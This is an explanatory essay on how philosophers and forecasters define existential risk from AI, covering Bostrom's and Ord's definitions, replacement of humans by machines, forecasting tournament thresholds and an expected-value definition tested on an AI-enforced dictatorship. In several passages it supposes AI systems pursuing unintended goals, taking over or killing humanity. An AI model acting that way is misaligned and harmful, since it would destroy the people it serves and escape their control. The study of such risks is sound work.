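# Existential Risk from AI: Definitions, Causes and Mechanisms of Harm

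## What "existential risk" means, and how a cause differs from a mechanism

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity. It then follows the worry through the mathematician Alan Turing to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who cautioned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that conflict with what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later introduced the term "existential risk" in its present sense, for a range of threats that included AI, nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts.

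The claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe raises two questions. The first is what humanity would have to lose for the catastrophe to count as existential, and the second is how that loss would happen. A person can be sure of one answer and have no idea of the other. Most people would agree that human extinction qualifies, but many of them see no credible way for an AI system to cause it. Others think it quite likely that people will slowly hand their important decisions to machines, but doubt that this would count as existential.

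### What must be lost

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) begins by describing risks in general along three dimensions: scope (how many people are at risk), intensity (how badly each would be affected) and probability. It then uses scope and intensity to draw a grid of six boxes, with an example in each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
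| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. For a single person, it includes life imprisonment or a permanent, severe brain injury, because either radically reduces the chance of living the sort of life that the person aspires to. For a people, it includes permanent enslavement. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind, one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that such events would still be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

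Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk now threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction" or with a drastic and lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The new word "premature" excludes extinction that is physically unavoidable. If humanity has made reasonably good use of its potential before the universe becomes uninhabitable, Bostrom calls that an existential success. "Desirable", also new, makes explicit that someone has to judge which futures are worth having.

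He also redrew the grid. Scope now extends past "global" to "trans-generational" (numerous generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations), and severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those that are both pan-generational and crushing. Permanence was part of the meaning of "terminal" in 2002, but in the new grid it is part of scope.

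Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why that corner deserves its own name. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would prevent all future human history, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years.

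Bostrom defines four classes of existential risk in relation to technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that any civilisation could feasibly reach. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses and does not recover, progress levels off for good, or collapse and recovery repeat without end. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and cannot feasibly be corrected. It may never put its technology to good use, or it may begin well in a state that is bound to decay. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in good shape but later loses its prospects. Bostrom's main candidate for the cause is a hostile intelligence from outside,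 such as extraterrestrials.

Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, at least in principle, but calling a future a flawed realization or a ruination requires a view about what makes a future good. Bostrom accepts that his concept is therefore partly evaluative. He doesn't make existential catastrophes bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants very unlike us could carry it on.

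In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, he described this potential as the value of the best future we could realistically reach, out of all those humanity could still bring about through its choices. Extinction reduces that range to one future, in which no humans are left to make choices.

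Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes locked in, meaning practically impossible to change: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). These categories only partly match Bostrom's. His category of permanent stagnation includes unrecoverable collapse, but also a comfortable world that gives up technical progress for ever. Ord counts that world as a catastrophe too if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, although "dystopia" is a strained word for it. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child: nobody suffers at the time, but the choice may permanently worsen the child's future.

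Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to be existential, and asks only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes including this threshold in the definition as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Under that definition, a catastrophe that permanently destroyed a third of humanity's potential would not be existential. The concept of "potential" has critics, and in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) leans towards defining the loss in terms of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability), though she suspects that the two approaches coincide when potential is properly understood.

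### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential risk, as Greaves puts it, is a risk of an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe is an event, and the risk is the possibility that it will occur. Writers on the subject often confuse the two, which can make an estimate ambiguous. Convergence Analysis quotes a study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie in which each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand would wipe out humanity, or that one in ten thousand would merely carry some danger of doing so. The figure presumably refers to extinction itself, since any global pandemic carries at least a slight danger of it.

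A risk can also exist when catastrophe was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide on the evidence they have at the time, and on that evidence the probability was not zero.

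Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk. Greaves wants a definition of existential risk to cover cases such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Convergence Analysis recommends that anyone who means extinction write "extinction".

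Global catastrophic risk is a wider class than existential risk. Bostrom and Ćirković use the term loosely for risks that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, including disasters from which humanity recovers. In his interview, Ord mentioned one definition that requires a single disaster to kill at least 10 per cent of all people alive. The Black Death may have met that threshold, killing between a quarter and a half of Europe's population and perhaps one person in ten worldwide, yet European civilisation did not collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a threshold of roughly 10 per cent, but it counts the people affected. This threshold is much easier to meet, since mass unemployment could meet it without killing anyone. The paper also reserves the word "catastrophic" for harm that allows recovery, so existential risks form a separate level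 above catastrophic risks instead of a part of them.

### Four senses of "risk"

Even once the catastrophe is defined, the word "risk" is ambiguous. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses. It can mean an unwanted event that may occur, or the cause of such an event, as when an engineer calls insufficient testing a risk. It can also mean the event's probability, as in a 5 per cent risk that a chatbot answers falsely, or a statistical expectation, which is the probability multiplied by the cost. In her example of the last use, an AI system gives wrong medical advice in 1 per cent of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

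If "risk" in the sentence "AI is an existential risk" means an event, the speaker has some catastrophe in mind, perhaps a takeover by an AI system, and it makes sense to ask which one. If it means a cause, the speaker is saying that AI could start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, which a listener can accept while thinking that chain improbable.

If the risk is a probability, a claim about it is incomplete without a figure and a time period. Someone who gives no figure has claimed only that the chance is worth mentioning. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century, from all sources, at 10 to 20 per cent, and he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

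The fourth sense also counts the size of the loss, which can outweigh everything else. Bostrom's most cautious calculation supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. At about a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. Someone who reasons this way can call AI an enormous existential risk and also call disaster very unlikely. The reasoning assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live, which many moral philosophers dispute. Ord shares Bostrom's concern, but he told his interviewer that he had always found arguments of this type "a bit like a trick".

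So two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about the sentence, if one takes it to mean that AI could start a disaster and the other takes it to mean that AI probably will. Kasirzadeh stays neutral between the four senses and uses the causal one for illustration, which suits her subject of how routes to catastrophe differ.

### How it comes to be lost

A house fire shows the parts of such a route. The cause is somebody dropping a cigarette on a sofa. The sofa burns, the curtains catch, and smoke rises up the stairwell to the bedrooms; these steps are the mechanism, or pathway. The outcome is the final state, which may be a scorched living room, a destroyed house, or a dead family.

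One cause can lead to several mechanisms of harm. A fire started by a dropped cigarette can kill through smoke, or by weakening the beams until the roof collapses. One mechanism can also have several causes, since smoke spreads up the stairs whether the fire began with a cigarette, an electrical fault or arson. Safeguards can address either one. Inspecting the wiring removes one cause but does nothing about cigarettes. A closed fire door holds back smoke however the fire started, and a ladder under the bedroom window provides a way out if the door fails. The cause can still affect whether these later safeguards work, because an arsonist, unlike an electrical fault, can wedge the fire door open.

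Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a real case in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. It also describes an imagined case in which a tyrant or terrorist deliberately designs a deadly human virus. The causes have little in common, but in both cases the harm would spread by infection.

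Bostrom also imagined self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that consume the biosphere. Engineers could guard against an accidental release by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, or by keeping them in sealed containers. Someone who wanted to destroy the world would skip those precautions. Bostrom therefore put deliberate release first and accidental release sixth in a list of ways humanity could go extinct, tentatively ordered from most to least probable.

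With AI, the causes are more varied. Grey and Segerie sort them into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend) and systemic causes that no single actor controls. They sort risks this way to find where someone could intervene, and they treat the severity of the harm as a separate dimension. Any of these causes can lead to harm in more than one way. Competition between companies, for instance, may lead a developer to release a system before testing it properly, or lead a bank or a ministry to let AI make decisions that its staff would rather make themselves.

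The literature does not always use "cause" and "mechanism" consistently. In their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as "initiating mechanisms", which are causes in the sense of the house fire example. They also write that a process capable of devastating global institutions would need "an additional mechanism" to eliminate the survivors, using "mechanism" to mean a step between the cause and the outcome. Kasirzadeh calls the steps a "causal pathway".

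It can also be hard to separate a catastrophe from its cause. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road and so setting off a chain of unforeseeable consequences that brings a permanent totalitarian regime to power a century later. It seems odd to call the helping itself a catastrophe. Greaves points out, however, that we can't exclude such cases by requiring the harm to be part of the event, as the deaths are part of what people mean by the Boxing Day tsunami. That rule would also exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, since most of what humanity loses by early extinction is the lives people would have had in the ages afterwards.

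Sienicki and Sienicki describe five steps that a disaster caused by AI would have to follow: a hazardous process has real effects in the world, the effects spread on a large scale, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need for a viable future. Each step requires its own argument, so evidence that AI can do serious harm is not evidence that humanity could not recover from it. The order is illustrative, as some steps may coincide.

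They also give a formula for the end of the chain. Let P be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q the probability that humanity, once in that catastrophe, escapes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment (the lasting loss of meaningful influence over its own future). The probability that such a catastrophe occurs and leads to an existential outcome is P × (1 − Q). With invented figures of 10 per cent for P and 95 per cent for Q, this is 0.5 per cent. Better control of AI systems might halve P, and better preparation for recovery might raise Q to 97.5 per cent; either change alone would reduce the result to 0.25 per cent. The full formula adds a second term for existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, as when people gradually lose their influence while remaining alive and prosperous. Leaving this term out assumes that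 the probability of those outcomes is zero.

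## Must everyone die? Human extinction and replacement by AI

Humans could go extinct while AI systems carry on, running power stations, building more machines and perhaps settling other planets. People might die in a pandemic that somebody engineered with the help of AI, or they might gradually stop having children over several peaceful centuries. Whether this would also be an existential catastrophe depends partly on who belongs to "humanity", and people who agree that human extinction would be terrible can disagree completely about this case.

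### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves starts with this definition and revises it one phrase at a time to handle cases it misclassifies.

Her first change matches Bostrom's of 2013: the extinction must be premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does.

The term "human species" raises a further problem. Our descendants might evolve enough to count as a new species, and *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct even though every generation had raised children. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, calls this the problem of good extinction and imagines a successor species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Greaves extends the point to replacement by genetically enhanced people, AI systems or a rival species,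 which need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the replacements had the properties that make humans special. She takes these to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience, which gives humans an unusually large capacity for well-being. This suggests changing "the human species" to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

The definition also shouldn't be limited to life "on Earth", because Earth could become uninhabitable without the loss of anything of great value if people had already built equally good settlements on other planets. But it should specify where the life came from. Otherwise, the end of all life from Earth wouldn't count as a catastrophe if an unrelated alien civilisation survived. Greaves therefore settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

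Under this definition, the future with only machines in it is not an existential catastrophe if the machines are sentient as well as intelligent. If they feel nothing, it appears to be one, but in a footnote Greaves makes an exception for non-sentient AI that replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of beings of some other kind whose lives go very well. More fundamentally, she wants a long future containing many such beings, which non-sentient machines could in principle also bring about.

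Ord uses a different test. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would count any new kinds of moral agents that we "somehow give rise to" as part of humanity. A machine that could suffer and enjoy itself but could not respond to moral reasons might therefore pass Greaves's test and fail Ord's. The phrase "give rise to" also matters because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth millions of years after humanity died out, and it too would be intelligent life originating on Earth. Convergence Analysis prefers to say humanity "or its descendants" so that such a species does not count as our survival.

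Torres also describes an opposite problem, bad extinction. In this scenario, researchers upload a religious extremist's mind, transferring it to a computer that reproduces the workings of the brain. The upload copies itself many times, and the copies, which all share his beliefs, make themselves far more intelligent than any human. They destroy humanity, then colonise the cosmos and flourish. Earth-originating intelligent life has neither ended nor obviously lost its potential, so Bostrom's 2002 definition seems to imply that no existential catastrophe has occurred, though Bostrom himself clearly regards this sort of takeover as one. He could reply that such a future isn't "desirable", the word he added in 2013, but since the uploads flourish, he would have to object to their beliefs or to how they brought that future about.

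Torres's tentative solution is to define the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. This handles both problems, since we would care about the wiser species but not the fanatical uploads. However, the answer then depends on whose concerns count. Someone who hopes that machines will replace humanity and someone who dreads it would apply this definition to the same event and reach opposite conclusions.

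### Who "we" are

People who warn that AI may kill us all rarely specify who they mean by "us". Sauchelli approaches this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* through theories of what kind of thing each of us is.

According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, in the usual version one of the species *Homo sapiens*, while according to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Supporters of the psychological approach appeal to imagined brain transplants. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would wake up in the new body. The organism can also outlast the mind, as when machines keep it alive after it has permanently lost its memory and consciousness.

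If animalism is true, no non-biological AI system could be one of us, and a takeover that left only such systems would be our extinction, however admirable they were. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what a mind requires. Consciousness may need a biological basis such as a nervous system, which would also exclude digital systems. But if functionalism is correct, a mental state depends on the role it plays, not on the material that realises it, and an AI system with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity might be one of us. Sauchelli imagines such systems trying and failing to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster, in which case some of us would have survived on the functionalist view.

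He argues that writers on existential risk need a notion of "us" that includes our descendants, because otherwise ordinary evolution would eventually count as our extinction. The notion must also exclude dangerous AI, or humanity could count as having survived even if an AI system killed every human being.

Sauchelli tries out a property he calls H, which seems to satisfy both demands. Something has H if it is a member of *Homo sapiens* or another biological organism properly related to our species. The relation could be ancestry, perhaps combined with the ability to appreciate and develop our culture. This definition includes our evolved descendants but excludes machines.

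Neither theory of our nature accommodates H easily. If we are minds, H is probably just a property we happen to have, like living on Earth. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond present human limits, often believe that they could survive as uploads. Uploads would lack H, so those who do believe this cannot consistently use H to define the victims of an existential catastrophe. An animalist could revise the theory to say that we are living organisms of any species properly related to *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli calls this H-animalism and leaves open whether such an either-or property is suitable for determining what we are.

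Sauchelli also describes a case that seems to count against H-animalism. The environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. The procedure works, and their minds continue. An H-animalist has to call this our extinction, because the original organisms have not survived the replacement. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

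The table applies the theories to three futures. It assumes that the evolved descendants and the AI systems have minds much like ours, as far as each theory allows.

| Theory of what we are | Descendants become a new species | Only brains remain biological | AI systems replace us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism (*Homo sapiens* only) | extinct | extinct | extinct |
| H-animalism | survive | extinct | extinct |
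| Minds that need a biological basis | survive | survive | extinct |
| Minds that could run on any material | survive | survive | may survive |

Sauchelli does not choose between these theories, but he doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because he is not yet convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that characterises us. He adds that present systems might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

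If he is wrong about consciousness, his demand becomes very hard to meet. A machine with a mind like ours would be one of us, but it could still be dangerous, as a human murderer is. Perhaps the demand relies too heavily on the word "us". Killing eight billion people would be a catastrophe even if the killers belonged to humanity, and we can call it one without first deciding whether they did.

### Why it might matter that humans survive

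If only intelligence, culture and flourishing matter, replacing people with machines that have more of each looks like an improvement. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction and use our resources to create and sustain them.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns takes this argument seriously. Conscious machines could make scientific discoveries and enjoy culture, and they might live longer than we do, without disease or physical pain. She suspects many people would reply that humans should be the ones doing these things. But she thinks anyone who says this has to explain why human bodies matter, apart from what humans can do.

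Her explanation uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. From a cosmic point of view, it makes no difference whether humans or robots compose the music. It may still matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with other humans. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and concludes that humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She accepts that, on this view, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

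Sauchelli disagrees, arguing that a feeling of kinship can justify choosing one policy over another only if there is a strong enough reason why kinship should matter. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, suggests a possible reason. He argues that the timing of humanity's disappearance does not matter from an impersonal perspective, but that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children. This supports Finneron-Burns's idea that a personal concern can be legitimate even if its object does not matter impersonally. It gives less support to her insistence on human bodies, since a machine could remember us and continue our work.

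### How many survivors are enough?

Extinction in the strict sense requires every person to die. Finneron-Burns tests this requirement with a case called Last Man Standing, in which a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. The species has not died out, and a utilitarian who adds up welfare will think this outcome better than nothing if the survivors' lives are worth living. But Finneron-Burns doubts that people who work to reduce existential risk would be satisfied to hear that "a few happy people survived". By her definition, humanity has ended, because so few people are unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress.

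She admits that she can't say how many people there must be for humanity to exist, just as no one can say how many grains make a heap. But she thinks that humanity has ended in two other cases that don't depend on numbers, one where a virus removes everyone's ability to reason and one where every human being lives a wretched life. Billions of people may still be alive in both. The loss is real, but calling it "extinction" is confusing, since most people would take the word to mean that everyone had died.

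Forecasters need a numerical threshold so that others can check whether the predicted event has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Its 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years. Its extinction question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or reduce the global population below 5,000".

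Whether nuclear weapons or AI looks more dangerous depends on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 (median forecasts of 4 and 2.13 per cent), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction, defined as the death of nearly everyone (0.38 and 0.074 per cent). The AI experts gave higher figures for AI, 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

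According to Hadshar, some forecasters doubted that AI would cause extinction because hunting down the millions of people in remote places would take an AI system a lot of effort and gain it little. That may be a good reason to expect survivors, but it doesn't show that humanity would recover. If a million people were left in scattered settlements while machines controlled the rest of the planet, the tournament's cut-off would make this a catastrophe and not an extinction, even if humanity never recovered. Conversely, a fall to 4,000 survivors would count as an extinction even if their descendants repopulated the Earth.

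The tournament also had to define "human" for a question about the year in which humanity would go extinct. Williams gives the definition, under which a biological creature is human if it meets any one of three conditions:

- a chain of live births connects it to the humans of 2022;
- it could mate with them and produce viable offspring;
- at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify it as *Homo*.

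This is close to Sauchelli's H. Distant descendants count as human, however strange they have become, but uploads and AI systems do not. The superforecasters' median answer was the year 15,000, which may not be the date of a disaster, because a future in which everyone had happily become an upload would also count as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group put the probability at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

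The researchers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's. A member of the team explains in a reply collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Their substitute omits an important possibility, a booming economy run by AI systems in which billions of people live without any power, because neither the population nor the output would fall below the cut-off.

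### Why extinction would be bad, if it would

In later work, Torres separates the badness of *going* extinct from the badness of *being* extinct. Going extinct is the process, including any suffering and early death. Being extinct is the resulting state, in which nobody is left to suffer but all the people who might have lived never will. Someone who cares only about the process thinks a catastrophe gets worse with each death and stops getting worse when the last person dies. Someone who also cares about the state, as Parfit did when he compared the two nuclear wars, thinks the last death makes the greatest difference.

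The disagreement comes from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. This makes even painless early extinction an enormous loss if future lives would be good on the whole. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and never existing does not harm anyone. Greaves says it is less clear what such views imply about extinction, since they come in several versions.

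Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar restriction from contractualism, the view that conduct is wrong if individuals could reasonably object to it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

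Suppose that people gradually stop having children, nobody is distressed, and conscious machines with excellent lives replace them. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody has been harmed. On the total view, the machines' welfare counts towards the sum, so the change may be for the better. The two views usually conflict, but here neither gives a reason to object, so an objection would have to rest on valuing humans in particular.

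If the machines kill everyone instead, the person-affecting view condemns the killing because of what it does to its victims. The total view also counts those deaths as a great loss, but a large enough population of flourishing machines could outweigh it. Many total utilitarians would still oppose the attempt, because nobody could be sure beforehand that the machines would be conscious or live well.

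Some philosophers think that humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and cites its capacities for language, moral understanding, art and science. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) rejects such values, arguing that they will conflict with the welfare of future lives and that their defenders have no plausible way to resolve the conflict. Appeals to these values may also do little to support the case against replacement by AI, since a sufficiently advanced machine could have every capacity on Frick's list.

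Others doubt that human extinction would be bad on balance. Greaves mentions views that give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. She also mentions the argument that humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without us. This could be true even on the total view.

This dispute affects the definition of existential catastrophe, because Greaves defines one as an event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She suggests that someone who denies this because of the harm humans do to animals could set the scale by the value of the human lives alone. She leaves open what benchmark other doubters should use, but thinks they would probably still regard some events, such as a global totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes.

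## Must the loss be irreversible? A world dictatorship kept in power by AI

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use a hypothetical example, Example A, to test the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and there is no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and nobody survives. By the simplest definition, the eruption was the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would rather say that the catastrophe came when the regime took over, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

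Bostrom's definition handles this case well, since it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a totalitarian regime again controls the Earth, but this time humanity has a slight chance of one day escaping. If we don't call this takeover an existential catastrophe because the loss may not be permanent, we exclude just the kind of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent. But if we do call it one, and people later overthrow the regime and recover, we will have applied the term to a loss that wasn't permanent.

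AI is one reason to take both examples seriously, although neither mentions it. A regime that automated its surveillance and policing would need fewer officers and informers, so fewer people could refuse its orders. Greaves describes a version, discussed below, in which powerful AI makes a dictatorship permanent without the public knowing.

One response to Example B is to classify the takeover by what it eventually leads to. Greaves considers a definition under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If the chance of overthrowing the regime is 1 per cent, then on the day after the takeover the probability that an existential catastrophe has occurred is about 99 per cent. This position is consistent, and it need not distort anyone's priorities, since preventing such takeovers still reduces existential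 risk. However, nobody living under the regime could be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe while any chance of recovery remained.

The definition also covers helping somebody across the road, if that unforeseeably brings a tyranny to power a century later. Greaves suggests that the definition could exclude this case by requiring that the event lead to the loss predictably, or at least in a way that doesn't depend on tiny details. But if predictability matters, it may be more natural to define the catastrophe by how large a loss people could expect at the time of the event.

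### What "potential" could mean

Bostrom and Ord both define the loss in terms of humanity's potential, so whether Example B counts depends on what potential means. Ord leaves this partly open. Convergence Analysis quotes him as making "a deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. But he wants to include catastrophes that leave "some remote chance of recovery".

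Greaves tests three readings on a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A global regime's structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. She thinks this chance is good to have, but too small to stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe.

Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Every loss of potential would then be irreversible by definition, because a future that has become impossible stays impossible. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so perhaps loses for ever a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there. But because of the escape hatch, the best possible future is exactly as good as it was before the takeover, so humanity would have lost no potential.

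Taken literally, this reading may not even count extinction as a loss, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom, however unlikely that is. To the reply that only realistic possibilities matter, Greaves answers that a possibility's probability is what makes it realistic. A cut-off would also produce strange results. If "realistic" meant a probability of at least 1 per cent, a regime with a 1.1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact, while one with a 0.9 per cent chance would destroy nearly all of it.

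If potential instead means expected value, it falls whenever probability shifts from much better futures to much worse ones, even if the better futures all remain possible. The dictatorship with a small chance of escape then counts as a catastrophe because a good future has gone from likely to very unlikely.

The remaining reading of "potential" is expected value on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can. This is close to the everyday sense, in which a lazy but gifted student has potential. But dictators are part of humanity too, and the best thing they could do is resign. On this assumption the regime would end tomorrow, so its existence would hardly reduce our potential. Applying the assumption only to the people under the regime might still give the wrong answer. Suppose that an uprising has a 1 per cent chance of success given how people are likely to behave, but would have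 a 60 per cent chance if everyone stopped cooperating on the same day. Their potential would still be more than half of what it was. Greaves objects more generally that many of these scenarios are worrying precisely because we don't expect humanity to follow the best course, and this reading excludes them by assuming that it will.

She concludes that the only satisfactory reading of "potential" makes it equivalent to expected value, and that using expected value in the definition would be less confusing.

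### The expected-value definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed such a definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Greaves specifies that the fraction is of the value of humanity's future, which she defines as the amount of value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This includes our effects on other animals but excludes the pleasures of distant aliens we will never interact with. Because this amount is a difference between two values, it doesn't depend on where zero is on the scale.

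Let EV(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, EV(C) its expected value if an event C occurs, and EV(X) its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(C) > α × (EV(now) − EV(X)).

The left side is the loss the event causes. The bracket on the right is the loss extinction would cause, and α (alpha) is the fraction of that loss which an event must exceed. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

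To apply the formula to the dictatorship, suppose extinction is worth 0, today's prospects are worth 100, and a future spent entirely under the regime is worth 2. Suppose also that escape restores the full 100. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.98. A 10 per cent chance of escape makes it 11.8, and a 40 per cent chance makes it 41.2.

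The loss from the takeover is therefore 97.02, 88.2 or 58.8. With α at 0.5, the loss has to exceed 50, and all three takeovers are existential catastrophes. With α at 0.9, it has to exceed 90, and only the takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape qualifies. On these values, the takeover counts at the lower threshold if the chance of escape is below about 49 per cent, and at the higher threshold if it is below about 8 per cent. The higher threshold seems closer to what Ord means when he requires that very little of our potential remain, because it would be odd to say this of people who had a two in five chance of complete recovery.

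The definition solves the puzzle of Example B. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe depends on what it did to humanity's prospects at the time, so a later escape doesn't change whether it was one. The loss need not be irreversible, as long as recovery is unlikely enough.

The figure of 2 for life under the regime is a moral judgement, and the result is sensitive to it. If people under a stable dictatorship led fairly good lives and that future was worth 60, a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape would leave prospects of 60.4. This would be a great loss, but not an existential one at either threshold. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader complained that the definition depends entirely on the word "value", which people interpret in very different ways. For devout Christians, he said, conclusive proof that the story of Jesus was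 a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. The authors replied that they had deliberately made value subjective. Another reader added that people can discuss expected value quite clearly as long as they tell each other what they value.

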